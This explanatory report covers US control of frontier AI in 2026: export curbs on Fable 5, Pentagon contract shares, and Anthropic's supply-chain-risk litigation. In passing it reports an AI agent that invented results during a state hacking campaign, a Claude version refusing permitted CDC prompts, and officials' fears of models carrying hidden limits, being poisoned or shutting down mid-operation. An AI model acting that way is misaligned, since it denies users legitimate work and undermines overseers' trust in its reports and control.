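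Few of the critics oppose such a power altogether. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that officials should be able to block a model that outside tests showed to be too dangerous, with protection against arbitrary decisions. The Center for American Progress has proposed giving the president temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review. Both proposals would require Congress to pass a law, as it did for satellites.

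### Foreign customers and other suppliers

Foreign governments and companies lost access to Fable 5 without warning, and their contracts usually offered no remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses stopped in the middle of their work. At first, the order made no exception for allies. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

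Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States stopped deliberately weakening the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. A promise of access was not enough for countries that had come to depend on the signal. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though most of its members were American allies, and China and Russia also invested in alternatives. Together these systems cost tens of billions of dollars.

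That response would be harder to copy with AI. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China together have about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier models, and the cost of the best models keeps rising. Most countries can run an open-weight model on their own computers much more easily than they can train a model themselves. The best open-weight models now come mainly from China.

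Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, about two weeks after Fable 5 returned. British and American government testers found that it could carry out parts of a cyberattack but was well behind the best closed models:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest models |
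| Taking full control of a program, in 41 tasks | 0 | About 20 |

The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions would probably do less. A foreign customer may prefer a somewhat weaker model that nobody can withdraw to a better one that might be withdrawn. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that the American restrictions could help Chinese companies sell models abroad, and The Cairo Review makes a similar point about open models.

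These are mostly predictions. The French warning shows that the order damaged trust, but not how many customers have left. Buyers also have reasons to distrust Chinese suppliers. Beijing could restrict its companies' next generation of models, though it could not easily take back weights that people have already downloaded.

### Controlling a service and controlling a file

A company that hosts its own model can turn it off everywhere within hours, which no official could have done to a satellite in orbit or a copy of PGP. Hosting also lets the company record misuse, close individual accounts and add safeguards without users having to install anything. In these respects, an AI service is easier to control than any other product the United States has tried to keep from foreigners.

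Export controls are hard to apply selectively to an online AI model. A customs officer can stop one shipment, but Anthropic had no quick way to exclude foreigners while keeping Americans online, so an order meant for foreign users cut off everyone. Better identity checks would add cost and require companies to collect more personal information, and a foreign spy could still use an American's account.

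Officials can block a company from releasing a model's weights, but after release anyone can keep a copy, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Controls can therefore work well only before publication, as with encryption software. Even then, the law may not help much, because export rules generally exempt published information and Biden's control on weights deliberately excluded open models.

Unpublished weights fall between the two. Rozenshtein considers them the clearest case for export control, because whoever has them has the technology itself. But a strict deemed-export rule could bar foreign researchers from their own laboratories, including some of the people needed to fix a dangerous model. And if a thief copies the weights, the developer can't stop the thief from running the model by shutting down its own service.

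## Who pays for frontier AI and why governments treat it as strategic

The US government could take Anthropic's newest models off the market in June 2026, but cancelling its own orders would have done the company little financial harm, because private customers and investors supply nearly all of Anthropic's money. The Pentagon therefore cannot shape AI as its main customer, the way it shaped early chips. Officials have other means of influence, and they think AI is important enough to use them.

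### The government's share of revenue

The Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in June and July 2025. Each was worth at most $200 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon awards contracts to xAI, Google and OpenAI*. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that by about March 2026 the department had committed only around $2 million under OpenAI's contract. A separate OpenAI contract to train staff at Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network-defense organization, was worth more, at $3.5 million.

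Anthropic offers the best comparison because it published its accounts before a planned public share sale. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that pace, it took in $200 million about every 26 hours.

Anthropic's defense business was small relative to its revenue. After the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, its head of public sector sales, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said he expected it to lose more than $150 million a year from existing and anticipated Defense Department contracts (The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). That figure is roughly 0.8 percent of the company's revenue at the time, which was running at about $19 billion a year. Anthropic was suing over the designation,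 so Ramasamy had no reason to understate the loss.

The table compares that share with the early computer and chip figures and with Palantir, a data-analysis company that depends heavily on government work. The Palantir figure comes from TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*.

| What the government bought | Period | Government share |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's stored-program computers, for SAGE alone | 1952–1955 | 80% of revenue |
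| American integrated circuits | 1962 | 100% of sales |
| American integrated circuits | 1965 | 55% of sales |
| American integrated circuits | 1978 | 10% of sales |
| Palantir's products | 2025 | 54% of revenue |
| Anthropic's products, for defense | March 2026 | About 0.8% of annual revenue |
| The same defense business at Anthropic's later pace | Third quarter of 2026 | About 0.2% of annual revenue |

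According to Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, the Apollo space program and the Minuteman missile used more than 95 percent of all chips made in 1965. This is hard to reconcile with Mowery's much lower figure of 55 percent of sales, but both are far above Anthropic's. Even in 1978, when the Pentagon had already lost much of its influence over chipmakers, the government's share was more than ten times Anthropic's.

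Even the whole federal government's AI spending is small compared with Anthropic's revenue. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, counts $7.2 billion in committed AI spending and $91.8 billion in potential contract value, nearly 99 percent of it for defense. The figures cover contracts from September 2023 to March 2026, according to Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, so the committed spending averages just under $3 billion a year. If Anthropic had received all of that, it would have equaled about 4 percent of the company's annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. The companies with the largest totals include Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and others that build systems for agencies.

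These numbers miss some government use. The Pentagon often buys AI through agreements outside the usual purchasing rules, which Poulson found hard to trace, and it gets some models through other contractors. TechYes explains that Anthropic and OpenAI also offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1, hoping the agencies would come to rely on them and keep paying. Even if Anthropic's defense income had been ten times Ramasamy's estimate, it would have been only 8 percent of the company's revenue in March. The investment-data company Sacra reports that no customer accounted for more than 10 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

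### Private money on the scale of Apollo

Cuéllar and colleagues point out that AI investment is comparable in size to the great government projects of the last century, but private industry is paying for it. They estimate that, in today's dollars, the Manhattan Project cost $27 billion and the Apollo program cost $318 billion. Anthropic alone had raised $126.8 billion by mid-2026, according to PitchBook (2026). Nolan reports that it has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing.

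The cloud companies spend even more each year. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft put about $410 billion into data centers and other capital projects in 2025, and they plan to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026. If the Pentagon had paid its four frontier AI contracts in full, the $800 million would have equaled 0.2 percent of those companies' 2025 capital spending.

The government was also a late customer for frontier AI. Anthropic already had more than 300,000 business customers when it sued over the Pentagon's labeling it a supply chain risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. GAO found that in some cases vendors brought AI to agencies that had set no requirement for it.

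Cloud companies now have more of the influence the Pentagon once had as a financier and early customer. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Anthropic spends much of its money on Amazon's chips and cloud services. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that such arrangements inflated the value of AI companies, because the investor got much of its money back as sales. Anthropic's revenue growth since then suggests customer demand was real, but a developer still has to consider what its cloud supplier wants.

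### How the state steers without being the main customer

The law gives officials more influence over developers than their orders do. At Anthropic's third-quarter sales pace, an order stopping all its sales for one day would cost it about $185 million, more than the yearly defense business Ramasamy expected to lose. The June order covered only two models but lasted almost three weeks.

Investors have to take this risk into account. In its prospectus for potential shareholders, Anthropic warns that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)). The prospectus also mentions nationalization, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate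 to release its next model, for fear that a similar order would cost it billions of dollars.

Land and electricity give officials another way to influence developers. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centers to companies that met security standards. In July President Trump replaced that order with his own, directing agencies to speed up permits and make federal land available. The Energy Department chose four sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium for the first atomic bomb. A government that leases a site or approves a power plant can attach conditions. But companies can build on private land, and utilities and local officials make many of the decisions about power and permits, so security agencies have only partial control.

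Security rules also determine who gets secret information. The 2025 contracts allowed the four developers to receive briefings on military missions and threats, along with data for testing their models. In exchange, the companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models and comment on its AI strategy, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) by The Intercept, which sued to obtain the documents. A developer might value the briefings and data more than the payment.

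Purchasing still gives the Pentagon some influence. Anthropic feared losing 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other companies that depend on the department, on top of the department's own contracts. The Pentagon can also still switch suppliers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with seven other companies to put their AI on classified networks, according to the German broadcaster DW. As of September, it expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

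Private money has therefore not made AI companies independent of the state. According to the Cairo Review, they need the state for chips, power, permits, contracts and access to foreign markets. Their large spending commitments probably make them more cautious, because a company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing can't afford a long interruption in sales. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, on subjects including cybersecurity and defense procurement.

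### Why officials call frontier AI strategic

The best evidence that frontier AI matters to national security comes from hacking. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that used its coding agent against about thirty organizations, and it attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data. Only a few break-ins succeeded, and the agent sometimes invented results, so people had to check its work.

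Models have improved quickly since then. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company to completing more than half of it in eighteen months. A full attempt cost about £65. No public model could finish that attack, but in the July tests of Kimi K3 the strongest closed models finished a different one more than half the time. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos reportedly found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A government that learns of such flaws first can fix its own systems or use the flaws to break into those of others.

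Code-breaking offers a similar advantage. The discoveries that led to the December pause in cryptography research show that AI can now find mathematical weaknesses in encryption that people use. Before 2026, a few highly trained specialists, many of them at the NSA, did most of this work.

There is less evidence on intelligence analysis. The 2025 contracts list it as an intended use, and The Intercept cites a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. This shows that commanders thought the model useful enough for a war, but not whether it made their decisions faster or more accurate, which outsiders can't easily find out.

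AI's most important effect may be on AI research. Anthropic's prospectus states that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. Infobae's report on the filing put the share of code at more than 90 percent in September. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, which gives companies a legal reason to be careful. But the amount of code a model writes is a poor measure of how much faster the research goes.

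If AI does speed up research, a small lead becomes more valuable. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another, and each doubles its research speed once it has built a certain model. In the six months before the rival builds that model, the leader does twelve months' worth of ordinary research. The rival is still six months behind, but that now amounts to twice as much progress. The rival could shorten the gap by stealing the model or training on its answers, which is one reason officials worry about both.

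### What early computers had in common with AI

Early computers served codebreakers, bomb designers and air defense, and the same technology ran payrolls and airline reservations. A product can therefore have great military importance and still become an ordinary business tool.

AI products change less from one customer to another than early computers did. The weapons laboratories needed unusually powerful computers and had to write special programs for them. The same frontier model can help a bank's programmers, an intelligence analyst and a hacker, and each can give it instructions in plain English. The IBM 701 was also a general-purpose machine, but IBM built only nineteen, so a government could see who had one.

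Officials also have less time to review AI models than they had to review early computers, because many models stay at the frontier for less than a year. Engineering Research Associates waited a year for permission to sell a commercial version of its codebreaking computer. With Fable 5, the government intervened three days after the model became public.

AI models are also easier to steal than computers were. The Soviet engineers who copied IBM's System/360 still had to build the machines, whereas a model's stolen weights are a finished product.

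Foreign open-weight models such as Kimi K3 have no close parallel in the 1950s, and they may mean that American restrictions on closed models gain only months. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* says that open weights give a government the most control, because no company can take them away or limit how the government uses them. This is a sensible reason for the Pentagon to include Reflection, a startup that makes open models, among its suppliers. The paper also argues that open models had caught up with closed ones, but Kimi K3's results in the July tests contradict this for hacking, where a government would most want the best model. Open models may be good enough for routine work, such as summarizing reports.

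### The case that AI is an ordinary technology

Some researchers think officials exaggerate how quickly AI will change the balance of power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Those technologies took decades to transform economies because organizations had to change how they worked. Cuéllar and colleagues expect AI to have profound effects, but they also note that broadband, cloud computing and mobile devices spread more slowly than technologists had predicted. Federal purchasing fits this pattern so far. Dawson and colleagues found that 87 percent of AI vendors held only one or two government contracts, and describe the government as still experimenting.

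AI is spreading quickly by some measures. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and more than 1.3 million Defense Department staff had used the department's AI portal by May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). However, staff use of a chatbot does not show that the military has reorganized around AI.

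A technology can be strategically important without spreading widely. A small team with a very good model can look for flaws in a foreign network even if most of the economy has hardly changed. Slow adoption may make the danger worse, because an attacker needs to find just one useful flaw, while defenders have to repair every affected computer. Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI is finding flaws faster than organizations can fix them.

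The AI-run attacks seen outside laboratories also provide the skeptics' best evidence, because they have mostly used familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software. Organizations with good basic security were much harder to break into. A government that spent more on ordinary maintenance would therefore prevent many of these attacks without controlling any AI model. Maintenance helps less against the newly discovered weaknesses in encryption, because even a careful organization has to wait for software that uses a safer method.

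### Whether companies profit from strategic language

AI companies have reasons to describe their products as powerful and dangerous. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some of the companies' warnings use the old sales tactic of spreading "fear, uncertainty and doubt." Developers need enormous amounts of capital and may have no lasting technical advantage, so each wants investors to believe that it leads the field. The Cairo Review criticizes Anthropic for too often combining two separate claims: that advanced AI needs strong safety rules, and that American companies must stay ahead of China. A company that persuades officials of the second claim may get easier permits and tighter restrictions on its foreign competitors.

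The Pentagon has made this problem worse by asking the companies for advice. Its 2025 contracts call on them to forecast risks from future models so that the military can "avoid strategic surprise." Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that developers' forecasts offer little evidence and tend to stress risks that benefit the companies, such as an AI arms race. AT&T was in a similar position when it helped with the Pentagon's 1981 study, and officials should again expect advice that favors the companies providing it.

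Strategic language has also cost the companies money. Anthropic kept its most capable model from the general public because of the danger it described, and its warnings about hacking probably made officials more willing to shut off Fable 5. It could have sold more if it had said less about the dangers, so a company interested only in sales would have had reason to be quieter by June. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was sincere, since calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity.

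Companies' motives matter less where outsiders can check their claims. The hacking results come partly from British and American government testers, who are not raising money from investors. Other cryptographers can examine a published attack on a cipher. Forecasts of an arms race or of rapidly self-improving AI are much harder to check, so they deserve more suspicion when they come from a company that would benefit. Government testers are not entirely neutral either. The NSA wants early access to the models it evaluates, and a finding that a model is dangerous strengthens its case for getting it.

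## Classified use of AI and who sets its limits

Defense work brought in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, but by early 2026 the Pentagon was using the company's model, Claude, on its classified networks. Anthropic wanted to forbid two kinds of use, but the Pentagon would accept no limits except those set by law. When the company refused to give in, officials tried to cut it off from every firm that does business with the armed forces. Two courts have since disagreed about whether that was legal.

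### How a commercial model reaches a classified network

Classified networks have no link to the public internet, so an agency that wants to use an AI model on one needs its own copy, running on computers inside the network. Amazon and Microsoft operate separate cloud regions for secret and top secret data. In November 2024 Amazon, Anthropic and Palantir announced that defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude through Palantir's software in a cleared part of Amazon's cloud.

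The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the other steps:

1. The government clears the company. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.
2. The developer supplies a suitable model. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers.
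3. The cloud company and the Pentagon test the model with prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic answers questions but does not run or supervise the tests.
4. A contractor builds the model into its own product, and the companies that run the platforms accept Anthropic's usage policy.

Once a copy is running, Anthropic has almost no control over it. The company can't read the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or switch it off. To update Claude, it has to train a complete replacement, which must go through testing again. Claude Gov includes a tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block anything. Anthropic therefore has to rely on the customer's promise to follow the usage policy, and might never learn that an agency had broken it. By contrast, Anthropic ran the public version of Fable 5 itself and could shut it off for everyone.

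Employees with security clearances may see more of the classified use of AI. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relays a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA.

### What the agencies use the models for

The military began using Claude in its operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive hacking. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Claude in the bombing of Iran and in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The report on the raid relied on unnamed sources and gave little detail about how much Claude contributed.

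The June reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks fit with Ferreira's account of offensive operations. *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), a secondhand account published in August on a Russian security website, added Russia, North Korea and Iran to the list of targets. None of these reports establishes that Mythos helped the NSA break into a foreign network. China's minister of state security named Mythos as a danger in September but did not allege that anyone had used it against China, according to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*.

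The evidence is better for a test on American systems. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) quotes the head of the NSA as saying that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours." The official in CNA's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) said only that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which is a weaker claim because finding a flaw is easier than using it to break in. Constantin's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) explains that the government was testing its own defenses, and no outsider got in.

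By then the NSA's parent department had formally declared Anthropic's products a security risk.

### The two limits

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. The Pentagon asked for a new term that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare," in which weapons select and attack targets without a person making the decision.

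Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave separate reasons for limiting AI's use in surveillance and in weapons. He argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On weapons, he said that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. Bans on these uses could still cause disputes because their boundaries are unclear. For example, some missile defenses already fire automatically because people react too slowly, and an officer would have to work out whether Anthropic's terms covered them.

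Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that at a meeting in December Anthropic's leaders had suggested allowing exceptions if officials called the company in real time and asked permission. If his account is accurate, his objection was reasonable, because a commander under attack can't wait for a software company's permission. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in San Francisco, found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operations.

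Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a Pentagon software contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The Pentagon's files do not show whether the executive was worried about law, ethics or the model's accuracy. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept.

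Hegseth threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that these threats contradict each other, since invoking the act would imply that Anthropic is essential to national security, while the designation would imply that it is a danger.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal basis for the ban on commercial activity.

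The formal designation followed on March 3. It was based on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote on March 2 that the company had become an "unacceptable national security threat." On March 4 he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon then told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

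The designation also hurt Anthropic's business outside defense. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about it, and one partner switched to another company's model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract.

### Two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, and each led to a different court. Anthropic sued in both places on March 9.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
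|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court (Lin) | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (three judges) |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a defense purchasing law that dates from 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | March 26: Lin suspended the government's measures. | April 8: the judges refused to suspend the designation. |
| Main ruling | August 27: the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic. | September 25: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one. |
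| What follows | The government may not enforce Trump's ban or Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors. | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors supply. |

Lin decided that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public. She noted that the Pentagon had given the company high security clearances while the same two limits were in force, and had raised no supply chain concern until newspapers reported the dispute. She also found that the government's explanation kept changing. In mid-March Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After the company showed that it couldn't, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might instead "poison" a future version.

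The D.C. Circuit saw the same events differently in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two judges rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

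The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, and Lin thought an American company that argues openly about a contract could not be an adversary. The 2018 law refers to "any person," which gives officials more discretion. The judges also differed in how much they would trust the Pentagon. In April the Washington judges had weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

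Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other kinds of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer tell what might count as a supply chain risk. Its concern is fair, because a company can check its software for foreign code much more easily than it can predict which disagreement an official will consider disqualifying.

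On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number of cases to predict from. The court had not announced a decision by early December, so for now the Pentagon can exclude Claude, while civilian agencies can use it and defense contractors can buy it for unrelated work.

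### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's post on February 27, and it published part of the contract the next day. A few days later, after heavy criticism, it added a clause on surveillance. The Information reported Google's terms in April. xAI, now part of Musk's SpaceX, has published very little, but Axios reported in February that it had accepted the Pentagon's standard.

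| Company | Permitted use | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (its offer) | Most national security work | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | The Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance. | The system may not direct weapons by itself where law or Pentagon policy "requires human control." |
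| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | The system "should not be used" for mass surveillance without "appropriate human oversight and control." | The same wording applies. |
| xAI | All lawful uses | No separate limit is public. | No separate limit is public. |

OpenAI's surveillance clause is stronger than it may look because it also covers personal data that the government buys from companies. The weapons clause is weaker because it relies on Pentagon policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." That requirement does not rule out autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite the policy. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the limit. Outsiders can't check this without the full contract.

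OpenAI also said that it would run its own safety software, keep its models in the cloud and involve employees with security clearances. On that description, OpenAI has more technical control over its model than Anthropic had over Claude. The Pentagon evidently would accept a supplier with technical safeguards, as long as the contract did not let the supplier overrule a lawful order. Google's contract reportedly explicitly rules out such a veto and requires Google to adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

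In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater." He was criticizing a competitor that had just taken over some of Anthropic's business, and he later apologized for the memo's tone. But some of OpenAI's own staff joined Google employees in a court brief supporting Anthropic.

### Google and Project Maven

Google had faced a similar dispute in 2018. The Pentagon had started Project Maven the year before because drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied software that picked out objects such as vehicles and buildings. When its employees found out, thousands signed a letter that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that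 violated international norms.

Google's employees got the company to leave Project Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project and got a more capable system from other companies. Palantir became the main software supplier, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on one of Palantir's Maven contracts to about $1.3 billion. By 2026 the system included Claude, according to press reports.

Google gradually returned to Pentagon work. In December 2022 it was one of four companies to win a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. That December, its Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil. In April 2026 hundreds of employees asked the company to refuse classified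 work, but this time Google went ahead with it.

The Pentagon did not punish Google in 2018. The political climate was different then, and Google wanted to withdraw, so the Pentagon could replace it with another supplier. Anthropic wanted to remain a supplier and keep its conditions, which would have applied to every officer who used Claude.

### Who should decide

Hegseth's main argument was that Americans elect a president to command the armed forces, and nobody elected Amodei. That argument is convincing for particular operations, because a company doesn't know the secret facts behind them. If several suppliers each wrote their own rules, soldiers would also have to remember which rules came with which model.

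The argument is weaker on what counts as lawful. The executive branch's own lawyers usually decide that for secret work, and courts may not review their reasoning for years, if ever. The NSA collected Americans' telegrams for decades under SHAMROCK before Congress found out. Congress could settle much of the dispute by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Those limits would apply to every supplier instead of depending on one company's principles.

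Anthropic's supporters reply that a company may choose what it sells, and few people dispute this in principle. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to switch. The disagreement was over the penalty for refusing. The Pentagon has a good reason to keep a model it distrusts out of a contractor's weapons software, but that reason doesn't apply to a contractor that uses Claude for its payroll. If a company can also lose its civilian customers by refusing, other companies' acceptance of the Pentagon's terms is weak evidence that they think those terms are wise.

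Amodei's claim that the law lags behind technology is strongest for surveillance. The government can legally buy much of the location and browsing data that companies collect. Until recently, the labor needed to analyze that data protected most people. If an analyst needs two hours to turn it into a profile of one person, a million profiles would take two million hours, or about 1,000 analysts working for a year. If a model could produce each profile for 50 cents, a million would cost $500,000. Each purchase of data might be as legal as before, but Congress never had to consider profiling on this scale.

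The Pentagon's best practical argument is that it can't rely on a weapon or an intelligence system if the supplier can interfere with it. Older suppliers raised this problem less. AT&T, for example, ran Sandia for decades without a say over weapons policy. Unlike a chip in a missile, an AI model can refuse a task that the contract permits, because its training shapes which requests it will carry out. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its contractors to fix the problem.

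The government also said it feared Anthropic might build undisclosed limits into its products, according to Lawfare. Testing reduces this risk but can't remove it, since nobody can try every prompt. Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, but that is true of every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's were no riskier than others. Unpredictability is a good reason to test all models carefully and keep a second supplier ready, as the military did with chips in the 1960s. It justifies singling out Anthropic only if the company is more likely than its rivals to sabotage its own product, and the government presented no evidence of that.

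A developer's limits can make a military system more reliable. Chipmakers, for example, tell customers the temperature range in which a part will work. Amodei's warning about autonomous weapons was partly similar, since Anthropic knows better than the Pentagon how Claude fails. But chipmakers let the buyer decide whether to take the risk, and Anthropic did not. The Pentagon could reasonably have asked to see the test results and make that decision itself. The limit on surveillance is harder to settle this way, because Anthropic objected to that use even if the model worked well.

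## Government takeover, from telephones in 1918 to proposals for AI companies

When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic in February 2026, he wanted to force it to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, but he did not propose to take over the company. The federal government has taken over private businesses before. In 1918 it took control of most of the country's telephones and telegraphs, and in 1952 it seized the steel mills until the Supreme Court made it give them back. Some people on both the left and the right now want the government to own at least part of the companies that build frontier AI.

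### Forms of control

The table lists the main ways a government can control a company, from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What the government gets | Earlier example | Position in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Information about the company's work | Telephone companies' reports to the FCC | Biden required safety-test results in 2023; Trump revoked the order in 2025. |
| Priority orders | A place ahead of other customers | Korean War orders for metals | Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act in 2026. |
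| Board rights or shares | A voice in decisions, a share of the profits, or both | RCA in 1919; Intel in 2025 | OpenAI has reportedly offered shares. |
| Contractor-run public laboratory | Ownership of the site and the work, under private managers | Sandia in 1949 | No frontier developer works this way. |
| Temporary seizure | Control of the whole business in an emergency | American telephones in 1918 | None |
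| Ownership | Permanent control, with the profits and losses | British telephones in 1912 | None |

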